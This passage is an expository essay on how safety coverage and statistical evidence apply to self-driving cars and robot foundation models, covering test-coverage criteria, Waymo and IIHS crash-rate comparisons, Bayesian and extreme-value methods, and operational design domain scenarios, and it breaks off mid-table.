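# Safety coverage for AI systems whose inputs never repeat: self-driving vehicles, robots and language model agents

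## What coverage means when inputs never repeat

Safety coverage is the share of some defined whole that the evidence about a system's safety applies to. The whole might be a list of requirements, a catalogue of traffic situations, the total probability of everything the system will meet in use, or a set of inputs. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. It is harder to apply to self-driving cars, and to robots that run on large learned models, because these machines never receive the same sensor data twice. Anyone who argues that a system has been tested enough must first say what the tests covered.

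A driverless car on a freeway at night may come to a slanting row of cones that closes the right-hand lane. The car has to detect the closure, find a gap in the next lane and merge before the cones block its path. Human drivers do this without much thought, but closed freeway lanes have already led to recalls of driverless cars.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Suppose a programmer had hand-coded the merge as a rule: if there are cones ahead and they are in this lane, change lanes; otherwise carry on. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test has run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests have produced, so full coverage here needs one run in which the car changes lanes and one in which it does not. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also describes a stricter criterion, which requires tests to show that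 each condition independently affects the decision. Meeting it here takes a third run, with cones only in the neighbouring lane. Requirements coverage is based on the written requirements, such as "the car shall not enter a closed lane", rather than the code, and is a count of how many have a test.

According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), engineers use code coverage to guide how they write tests and to assess how complete a test suite is. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, since a line can work for one value and fail for another. Low coverage is still informative, because tests provide no evidence about lines they never run.

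Even that modest inference fails for a neural network. The network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and its behaviour depends on learned numbers, called weights, that are not written in the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. One photograph of an empty road could therefore give full statement coverage of a driving network, even if nobody had tested the network on an image of a traffic cone.

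Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Their program altered images to both activate new neurons and make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on an image but turned right into a guard rail on a slightly darker copy.

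The errors were real, but it is doubtful that coverage tracks errors in general. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* cites studies that found no significant correlation between such coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five language models. Coverage mostly rose with the variety of the test inputs, which makes it somewhat useful. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contained noise. A newly activated neuron is mainly a sign that the input was new, which is true of every input from a camera.

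### Why no camera frame comes back

Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, equips its newest cars with a 17-megapixel image sensor, and Waymo (2024) announced a design with 13 cameras. Frame rates vary, but NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer1-7B-Sample-AV-Data-Example*, a set of driving recordings, has 30 frames per second. At that rate, a camera recording continuously produces about 2.6 million frames per day.

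Even when the car is parked in front of the cones and nothing moves, its camera frames differ, because light arrives as separate photons and the number that a pixel collects varies at random. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes this variation, called shot noise, as a fundamental limitation, present even in a perfect sensor. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) gives its size as the square root of the average number of electrons that the pixel collects. For an assumed average of 1,000 electrons, the count typically varies by about 32 from one frame to the next.

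Rounding to digital values hides some of this variation. So be very generous, and suppose that each pixel independently has a 99.9% chance of showing the same value in two frames. The chance that all 17 million pixels match is then

0.999^17,000,000 ≈ 10^−7,400.

Ten thousand cars with 13 such cameras each, filming day and night for a century, would record about 10^16 frames, which makes roughly 10^32 pairs to compare. None of those pairs will match. (A completely overexposed camera is an exception, and not a helpful one.)

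Most differences between inputs are harmless, such as a little noise between two pictures of the same cones. Every useful notion of coverage therefore groups inputs together and treats a test of one as evidence about the others. Someone has to argue which differences are harmless, and the steering network that failed on a slightly darker image shows that intuition about this can be wrong.

### The systems under test

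How an evaluator can group inputs depends partly on what they can observe inside the system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical modular design as a chain. Sensors collect data, and a localisation layer places the car on a map. A perception module detects and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts their movements over several seconds, and a planning module computes a path. A control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. In such a car, an evaluator can check separately whether perception reported the cones and whether the planner, given that report, merged in time.

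An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensor data to driving actions, called a policy, as one optimisation problem. The purest version has no intermediate step where "cone" appears as an item to check. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "end-to-end" more broadly, to include the many current systems that keep structured intermediate results, such as lists of objects or maps of occupied space, but whose developers train all the parts for the final driving behaviour.

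Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end networks, which go directly from raw sensor data to steering commands. Waymo's design falls between these and modular systems. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals pass through the entire model, but the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory it proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that pure end-to-end designs risk failures that nobody can explain. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Explicit objects give the evaluator more places to measure, but a perception module can score well on its own tests and still omit what the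 planner needed, so the car can fail to merge even when every module passes.

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. Most are vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the policy as taking in camera images, an instruction in words and readings of the robot's own joints, and putting out a "chunk" of the next several actions. Google DeepMind introduced a current example in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). These models have a much more open range of uses than a car. Physical Intelligence, for example, offers models that customers fine-tune for their own tasks, workplaces and machines (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), so the developer has no fixed list of situations against which to measure coverage. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that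 some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### Small differences grow in a closed loop

All of these systems work in a closed loop: their actions change what their sensors receive next. If the car drifts towards the cones, the next frame shows the cones from the new position, and the next steering command is based on that frame. Replaying a recording breaks this loop. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't respond to the car. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react to what the car does.

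Suppose a policy recomputes its steering ten times a second and each step enlarges the car's deviation from the intended path by 5%. A deviation of 1 centimetre grows to 11 centimetres after five seconds and 1.3 metres after ten, enough to hit a cone. A good controller shrinks deviations, but a policy trained to copy human drivers has learned mostly from data in which the car was already on the intended path. Guan and colleagues explain that once the car strays, it can enter states that are rare in the training data, where the policy's errors compound.

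*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in some control problems where disturbances die away by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The result is a worst case for simple policies. In the paper's experiments, policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values, did considerably better.

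Evaluators therefore need to measure coverage by counting whole sequences of events rather than single frames. These must include sequences that occur only because of the system's own mistakes.

### Five meanings of "covered"

Measuring coverage first requires two descriptions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which the developer designed the system to work, including roads, weather, speeds and places. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations the system actually meets. Two fleets with the same ODD can have quite different profiles, for instance if one drives mostly at night, when road crews are out.

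Suppose the car has an undiscovered fault where it does not treat the lane as closed if a truck has knocked the first few cones flat. The developer reports that lane closures are "covered", which could mean any of five things.

1. The tests tried every stated condition. This answers the question of whether each item on a list has at least one test: freeway, night, rain, lane closure. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) makes the list more systematic by crossing the conditions of the ODD with 21 driving behaviours, each combination giving a family of scenarios with criteria for passing. A checklist exposes plain omissions cheaply. But one closure with upright cones ticks the box, and twenty yes-or-no conditions already have 1,048,576 combinations. Flat cones are missing because nobody listed them.

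2. The tests sampled the scenario's parameters densely. Here the evaluator describes the closure by numbers with ranges (a "logical" scenario), such as the car's speed, the spacing of the cones, the brightness and the gap in the next lane, and asks how far any untried setting lies from the nearest tried one. Ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 runs, and for twelve parameters a trillion. A failure can still hide between the grid points. The flat cones stay hidden however fine the grid is, unless someone made the angle of the cones a parameter.

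3. Most of the probability in use falls in classes already seen. After sorting what a fleet has met into classes, one can estimate the chance that the next situation belongs to a class that has never come up, which statisticians call the missing mass. This is the only one of the five claims that deals directly with what is absent from the catalogue. It doesn't say whether the system copes with the classes in the catalogue, or how dangerous the absent ones are, and it holds only while the operational profile stays the same. It also depends on how someone drew the classes: if "lane closure" is one class, the flat cones fall inside a class the fleet has met many times.

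4. A determined search found no more failures. The search, known as falsification, looks for scenarios that break a stated safety requirement. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates layouts of obstacles, runs a navigation system through them in a simulator and flags those in which it violates its safety limits. If the simulator can knock cones over, this is probably the best chance of finding the fault before the road does. A search that finds nothing is harder to read. It may mean that the system is good, or that the search was weak, and in neither case does it yield a probability of failure.

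5. A bound holds for every input in a defined set. Take one image of the cones and all the images that differ from it by at most two brightness levels at any pixel. There are 5^17,000,000 of them if each pixel holds a single number, and a mathematical proof can show that the steering output stays within limits for every one. It no longer matters that inputs never repeat. The price is that the claim stops at the edge of the set, and no change of two brightness levels lays a cone on its side.

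An observed accident rate is a different kind of evidence from all five. Dividing crashes by miles requires no description of what happened on any of the miles, so a crash into flat cones counts even if nobody had thought of them. For the same reason, a good average can hide a situation the car handles badly. Suppose a car meets a closed lane every 10,000 miles and mishandles one closure in a hundred. It makes one such mistake per million miles, and most of those mistakes may end without a crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) also points out that arguing from a large record of safe driving is impractical before mass deployment, because developers can do only so much trial driving. Coverage describes which conditions the testers tried but not whether the car passed, so a car could fail in half the conditions on the list and still have full coverage.

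### Safety cases and unknown hazards

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It states a goal, a strategy for arguing it, and the supporting evidence and assumptions. *When and How Severely* (2026) contains a small example for a driving model with noisy sensors. The goal is that in each scenario the planner's behaviour under noise stays within the conditions of the ODD. The strategy requires the noise to stay below a threshold measured for that scenario and the share of severe outcomes to stay within a set limit. The evidence consists of the thresholds with their 95% confidence intervals, the measured severities, and the rule for passing. Separate thresholds matter because a single noise limit for all six scenarios was too strict for four of them. Writing out the argument also helps critics point to specific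 flaws, such as a missing scenario.

The car industry's scheme for missing scenarios is in the international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains, this standard covers hazards that arise because the function itself is insufficient or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. A perception system that runs exactly as built but misses a flat cone therefore falls under ISO 21448. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The flat cones begin as unknown and hazardous (area 3). They become known and hazardous (area 2) when a search or an incident reveals them, and known and safe (area 1) once engineers have reduced the risk to an acceptable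 level. The remaining scenarios, unknown but harmless, need no repair. The standard requires more than testing known scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists separate duties to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria and to keep monitoring the system in the field.

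## Working out what miles driven can show

The simplest evidence about a fleet's safety is how far it has driven and how much harm it has caused. The evaluator needs only a count of miles, a count of crashes and some statistics. How much this evidence can show depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### The failure-free calculation

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. Its reliability per mile is R = 1 − F, and the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is R^n. To show that the car beats some benchmark, the evaluator asks how likely a clean record would be for a car exactly as bad as the benchmark. If the answer is 5%, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that this car's failure rate is lower. For any confidence level C,

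R^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this formula to American road deaths. The 2013 rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 1.09 × 10^−8. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00 and the logarithm of R is about −1.09 × 10^−8, which gives n = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

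Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n miles with no failures is about 3/n. The same rule applies to a robot that has done a task fifty times without failing, where the limit is about 6% per attempt. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit over many uses. It is not the probability that this particular car is safe, which would depend on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

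Real fleets do crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a fatality rate rather than just bound it. They treated the number of deaths as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare, independent events. A Poisson count that averages x typically varies by about √x, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. A 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

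Showing an improvement on human drivers can take even longer. Write H for the human rate and λ for the car's true rate. To have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence, the fleet needs

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

If the cars are truly 20% safer, that comes to 11 billion miles. Settling for an even chance of detecting the improvement removes the 0.842 and brings the figure down to 5 billion. If the cars are only 5% safer, the 80% version needs 215 billion. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so the same questions need far fewer miles:

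| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

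Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. The software engineer Derek Jones later objected that their test fleet of 100 cars was arbitrary, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, replied that this changes the question. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer can show before anyone permits mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 cars would already have that permission.

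Both of them have a point, and the question that Strigini set aside has become a practical one.

### Serious injuries in Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. They had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That works out to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

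An exact Poisson interval works even for a count as small as three. The upper end, 8.8, is the average count at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer crashes. The lower end, 0.6, is the average at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. Dividing both by 58 gives a crash rate between 1% and 15% of the human one, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. This treats the 58 as exact, which it isn't, but chance variation in the human data is tiny because the figures come from billions of miles.

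Counting errors are a bigger worry than chance. Waymo takes injury severity from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal filing about a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. That crash may or may not be among the three. Suppose Waymo's count should be six and the human benchmark is double what it should be. The upper end for six events is 13.1, which is still 55% below the halved benchmark of 29. So even quite large errors would not change the conclusion that these cars seriously injure fewer people per mile.

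Waymo's figures through December 2025 also implied three such crashes, against about 38 expected over 170.7 million miles. The fleet therefore drove roughly another 100 million miles without adding to the count. At its earlier crash rate, the probability of this was about 17%, so chance could plausibly explain it. Late police reports could also have contributed.

The breakdown by city is much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for the Atlanta area, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, average drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have none. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, but about ten crashes were expected there, so luck is a very poor explanation for that result.

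### An outside count

Waymo designed this comparison, so an independent one is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It starts with the crash reports that American regulators require from companies operating automated cars. These include events that no driver would report, such as scraping the underside of the car on the way into a parking lot. The data on human drivers come from police records, which leave out the many crashes that drivers don't report.

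To make the two comparable, the researchers cut 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 down to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred under manual driving, along with two whose descriptions were unusable. They read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and counted both against the cars.

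Waymo is the only company that publishes its mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate can be calculated. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with injuries, the rates per million miles were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

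Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's figure comes from two crashes in just over half a million miles. Its exact confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars in Austin could be far safer than human drivers or far more dangerous. The ratio for cyclists, 1.19, is similarly uncertain because it comes from only three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

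Waymo's injury comparison and Teoh and colleagues' IIHS study both put Waymo's injury-crash rate at a bit under a fifth of the human rate. But Waymo's comparison uses 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars, each more than twice the corresponding IIHS figure. Waymo counts any alleged injury in its own crashes. It also adjusts the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports, and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The gap between the human benchmarks is wider in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 and the IIHS study's is 1.27.

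An evaluator who distrusts these adjustments can make a comparison that is deliberately biased against Waymo, using the higher count of Waymo's crashes and the lower IIHS benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower overall and 47% lower in San Francisco. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on the adjustments, but the size of the reduction, such as "82% fewer", depends on benchmark choices that reasonable people could make differently.

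Teoh and colleagues criticize the federal reporting system. Regulators do not require companies to report their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. Several companies may file reports on the same crash. Companies black out parts of the descriptions, and sometimes all of them. The data also do not distinguish remote workers who steer the car from those who only advise it. A 2025 amendment helped by raising the threshold for reporting minor damage. But three people reading every description cannot keep up with a growing fleet, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the present system is inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion.

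### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's formula for deaths can't be applied to the 271.3 million miles driven, even though that total is close to the formula's 275 million. The formula requires that no deaths occurred, and driverless Waymo cars have been in at least three fatal crashes.

The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right. The Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the federal filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist fell into the road, and Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that another car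 then hit the motorcycle. The third happened in Dallas in August 2026, after Waymo's data end, when a car threw a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

None of these looks like a driving error by the Waymo. The evaluator still has to count them, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

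That leaves at least two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.7 per 100 million, with an exact interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The figure of 1.09 is a poor comparison because it is based on people killed on all roads, while Waymo's rate is based on its vehicles' involvement in fatal crashes on city streets. A crash that kills one person may involve several vehicles. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison, with 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have about six such involvements over Waymo's distance.

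Two against six is encouraging, but drivers no better than average would do at least as well about 6% of the time, and any fatal crash missing from this list would weaken the result further. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) treats the whole comparison as unsettled, which is right for deaths but hard to reconcile with the IIHS results on injuries.

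### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these intervals assume one car with one failure rate, driving in one kind of traffic, but Waymo's record pools every software version since the service began. Waymo defends pooling as normal in vehicle safety research and adds that recent miles dominate the total. More than a third of the miles do date from the first half of 2026. But the pooled rate is still an average over versions, and it may differ from the rate for the version a passenger is riding in.

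If the latest release had driven 10 million miles and were exactly as dangerous as an average human driver, it would add about two serious-injury crashes to the expected total. The pooled interval, from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, is much too wide for those two crashes to be detectable.

The count of miles could instead restart from zero with the release. By the 3/n rule, the release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is better than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, that takes less than four weeks. For fatal crashes, it would need 136 million miles, or eight months, with no deaths, including deaths that other drivers cause. If Waymo changes its software more often than every eight months, no version will drive enough miles to show that it is better than human drivers on deaths.

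Miles driven on earlier releases are still some evidence about a new one, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged. They mainly show that the company's process for approving releases has worked so far. Strigini makes the same point about aircraft. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but a regulator certifying a new type still has the hard task of judging whether it will be a rare exception that kills many passengers before engineers fix its design. Waymo uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready, and does not claim that its crash statistics settle this.

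Changing where the cars drive has a similar effect. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the operational profile can change the danger about fourfold even for the same drivers. Waymo's cities so far have little snow. Both comparisons also leave out freeways, so neither contains any evidence about the closed freeway lane and its slanting row of cones.

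The formulas also assume that crashes happen independently. This is roughly true for human drivers, since one driver's drowsiness doesn't make others drowsy, but a fleet running identical software can fail all at once. A rare event, such as a city-wide power cut, might trigger a fault in many cars together and cause 20 serious crashes each time. If this has never happened in 271.3 million miles, then by the 3/n rule it could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. Twenty crashes per 90 million miles is 0.22 per million, which alone would match the human rate. A fleet with three isolated crashes on record could therefore still be as dangerous as human drivers if a shared fault can cause many crashes at once.

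There is no evidence of such a fault. But many miles can amount to only a few independent trials, and for failures that affect the whole fleet, the relevant count may be the number of power cuts, storms or map errors the fleet has been through.

The benchmark also matters, because the average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average shows that replacing human driving with these cars reduces crashes, but Teoh and colleagues caution that it does not make a deployment "safe". An attentive, sober driver would be a higher standard, but researchers can't easily calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

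Some biases favour Waymo. Almost half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes are down by 82% as well, so empty cars can't explain much of the gap in injuries.

Other biases probably make Waymo look worse than it should. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, a benchmark averaged over the whole day is too low for a fair comparison. Researchers lack the hourly mileage data to correct for this.

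Finally, crash statistics combine the crashes a car causes with those other people cause. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo the main contributor in only five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found it unlikely that Waymo could have prevented most of them. These findings are good news about the cars, but they also mean that a new fault could double the crashes the cars cause while barely raising the total. Regulators have ordered or accepted recalls of cars with good average records for roughly this reason.

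### Adding what was known before the driving

A bound calculated from miles alone ignores any other evidence about the car. Strigini finds this unrealistic, since nobody develops a vehicle without first taking many precautions. Bayesian inference is the natural way to combine earlier evidence with the driving record. The evaluator assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates and updates them as the car drives more miles.

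In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini applied this approach to the example of a commercial aircraft whose makers claim a probability of accident below 10^−9 per hour. By the 3/n rule, testing that claim takes 3 billion hours of flight, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In Strigini's summary of the argument, the operation that is feasible before certification adds almost nothing to the makers' existing confidence. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that the other evidence could justify such claims.

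Clean operation is weak evidence about the far future. Suppose the evaluator starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After n clean miles, the probability of m more clean miles is n/(n + m). When m = n, that is one half, so however long the clean record, it justifies only an even chance of the same distance again. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles through 2024, which by this reasoning gave them an even chance of another 50 million without one. The San Francisco crash happened in January 2025.

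A better starting point would help, but a complete set of prior probabilities is hard to defend. An engineer may be able to argue that there is a 90% chance that the car meets its design goal, but hardly anyone can say how the other 10% is spread out. In 2020, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues returned to Kalra and Paddock's problem with conservative Bayesian inference, a method that doesn't require the evaluator to supply a complete set. The evaluator states only what the evidence supports, and the method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

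In its simplest form, the evaluator has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to know whether it is below a less demanding limit p. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, and everything else just above p, where the car is unacceptable but a clean record is as likely as it can be for an unacceptable car. After n failure-free miles, the odds that the car is acceptable are at least

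θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

If p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, an evaluator who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An evaluator who starts with only 50% confidence needs 273 million miles, so the prior barely reduces the mileage needed.

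The prior claim also needs to be that the car is much safer than human drivers. If the evaluator is 90% confident only that the car is 10% safer, the required distance rises to about 685 million miles, because a car slightly safer than human drivers and one slightly less safe produce nearly the same records. This illustrates Strigini's point that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it.

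The simple formula stops working after a single death. The least favourable prior then puts its optimistic share at a failure rate of zero, which the death has ruled out, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. Adding a minimum failure rate fixes this. No car can get below that minimum, because other people will sometimes drive into the car.

Waymo has had two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Suppose that the floor is a tenth of the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, and that the evaluator is 90% confident beforehand that Waymo's rate is at most half the human one. In the worst case, this record raises the confidence that Waymo is better than human drivers from 90% to 95%. If the evaluator starts at 50%, it rises to 69%. Most of the confidence in the first case was there before the driving record was considered, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what it was based on.

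### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so evaluators can try to use them to estimate crash risk. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It is zero in a crash. The evaluator records the lowest value in each encounter, fits a curve to the close calls and extends it to zero. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the rarest outcomes.

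Suppose an encounter counts as a near miss when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Let y be how far below that line it gets. For a high enough threshold, the theory gives the probability of going further than y as approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ). The probability of a crash, given a near miss, is the value at y = 1.5.

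A fleet could use this method to estimate its crash rate before it has crashed, but the estimate is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. Suppose near misses happen every 1,000 miles and the scale parameter σ is 0.15 seconds. With ξ = 0, the curve predicts one crash per 22 million miles. With ξ = 0.1, it predicts one per million miles. With ξ = −0.1, the tail ends exactly at zero seconds, so the predicted crash rate is zero.

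A hundred near misses determine ξ only to within about 0.2 either way, so they can't distinguish among these three possibilities. Ten thousand near misses, which would take 10 million miles, narrow the margin to about 0.02. Even then, the predicted crash rate ranges from one per 9 million miles to one per 70 million, even if σ is known exactly.

More data would narrow this range but would not test the underlying assumption that crashes are near misses that went a little further. Waymo's record offers an indirect test, since it shows whether less serious crashes predict more serious ones. In its human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars have had about 18% as many injury crashes as the benchmark, and if one in 18 of those were serious, they would have had about ten serious crashes. They had three, a shortfall that would occur by chance less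 than 1% of the time.

The likely reason is that automated cars crash differently. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96% lower than human drivers', but its rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is only 48% lower, so these make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. Many of them are probably low-speed bumps from behind. A conversion from minor events to serious ones that works for human drivers therefore fails for these cars. It was too pessimistic here, but it could just as easily be too optimistic for another system.

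The three deaths also suggest that near misses are more useful for choosing which situations to test than for estimating the number of deaths. In one case a speeding car ran into a stopped queue, in another a motorcyclist hit a slowing car and fell into traffic, and in the third a collision in another lane threw a man across the road. An analysis of how closely Waymo's cars pass other road users would probably have done little to predict any of them.

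## Dividing the operating domain into scenarios

A fleet's crash record pools every kind of driving, so it contains little evidence about any one situation. An evaluator who wants to know how a car handles a closed freeway lane has to set up closures on a track or in a simulator, and decide how many to try and how they should differ. The usual method is to list the conditions the car must handle, write scenarios that combine those conditions with events, and count how many of those scenarios the tests include.

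### From a list of conditions to a test

The list describes the operational design domain (ODD). The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for the ODD and sorts conditions under three headings. Scenery elements are the fixed surroundings, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include rain, snow, wind, light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. A closed lane belongs under scenery, which has a subheading for temporary structures.

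ISO 34503 distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the conditions in the place where the car will work. ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition can include everything that occurs there, so the car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. Developers must also compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they cover.

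An ODD describes conditions but not events. "Freeway, night, dry, roadworks" applies both to a car merging at 60 miles per hour and to one parked on the shoulder. A scenario adds what the vehicle and other road users do. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed writing scenarios at three levels of detail, because no single level suits every use. Safety experts discussing hazards need ordinary language, engineers writing technical requirements need measurable ranges, and simulators need one value for every quantity so that tests can be repeated.

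The functional scenario describes the closed lane in words. At night, on a freeway, the car approaches a slanting row of cones that closes its lane, and it has to merge into the traffic on its left. The logical scenario turns this description into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter. The ranges here are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
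|---|---|---|
| Car's speed on approach | 40–65 miles per hour | 58 |
| Distance at which the first cone comes into view | 50–300 metres | 140 |
| Length of the slanting row | 50–250 metres | 180 |
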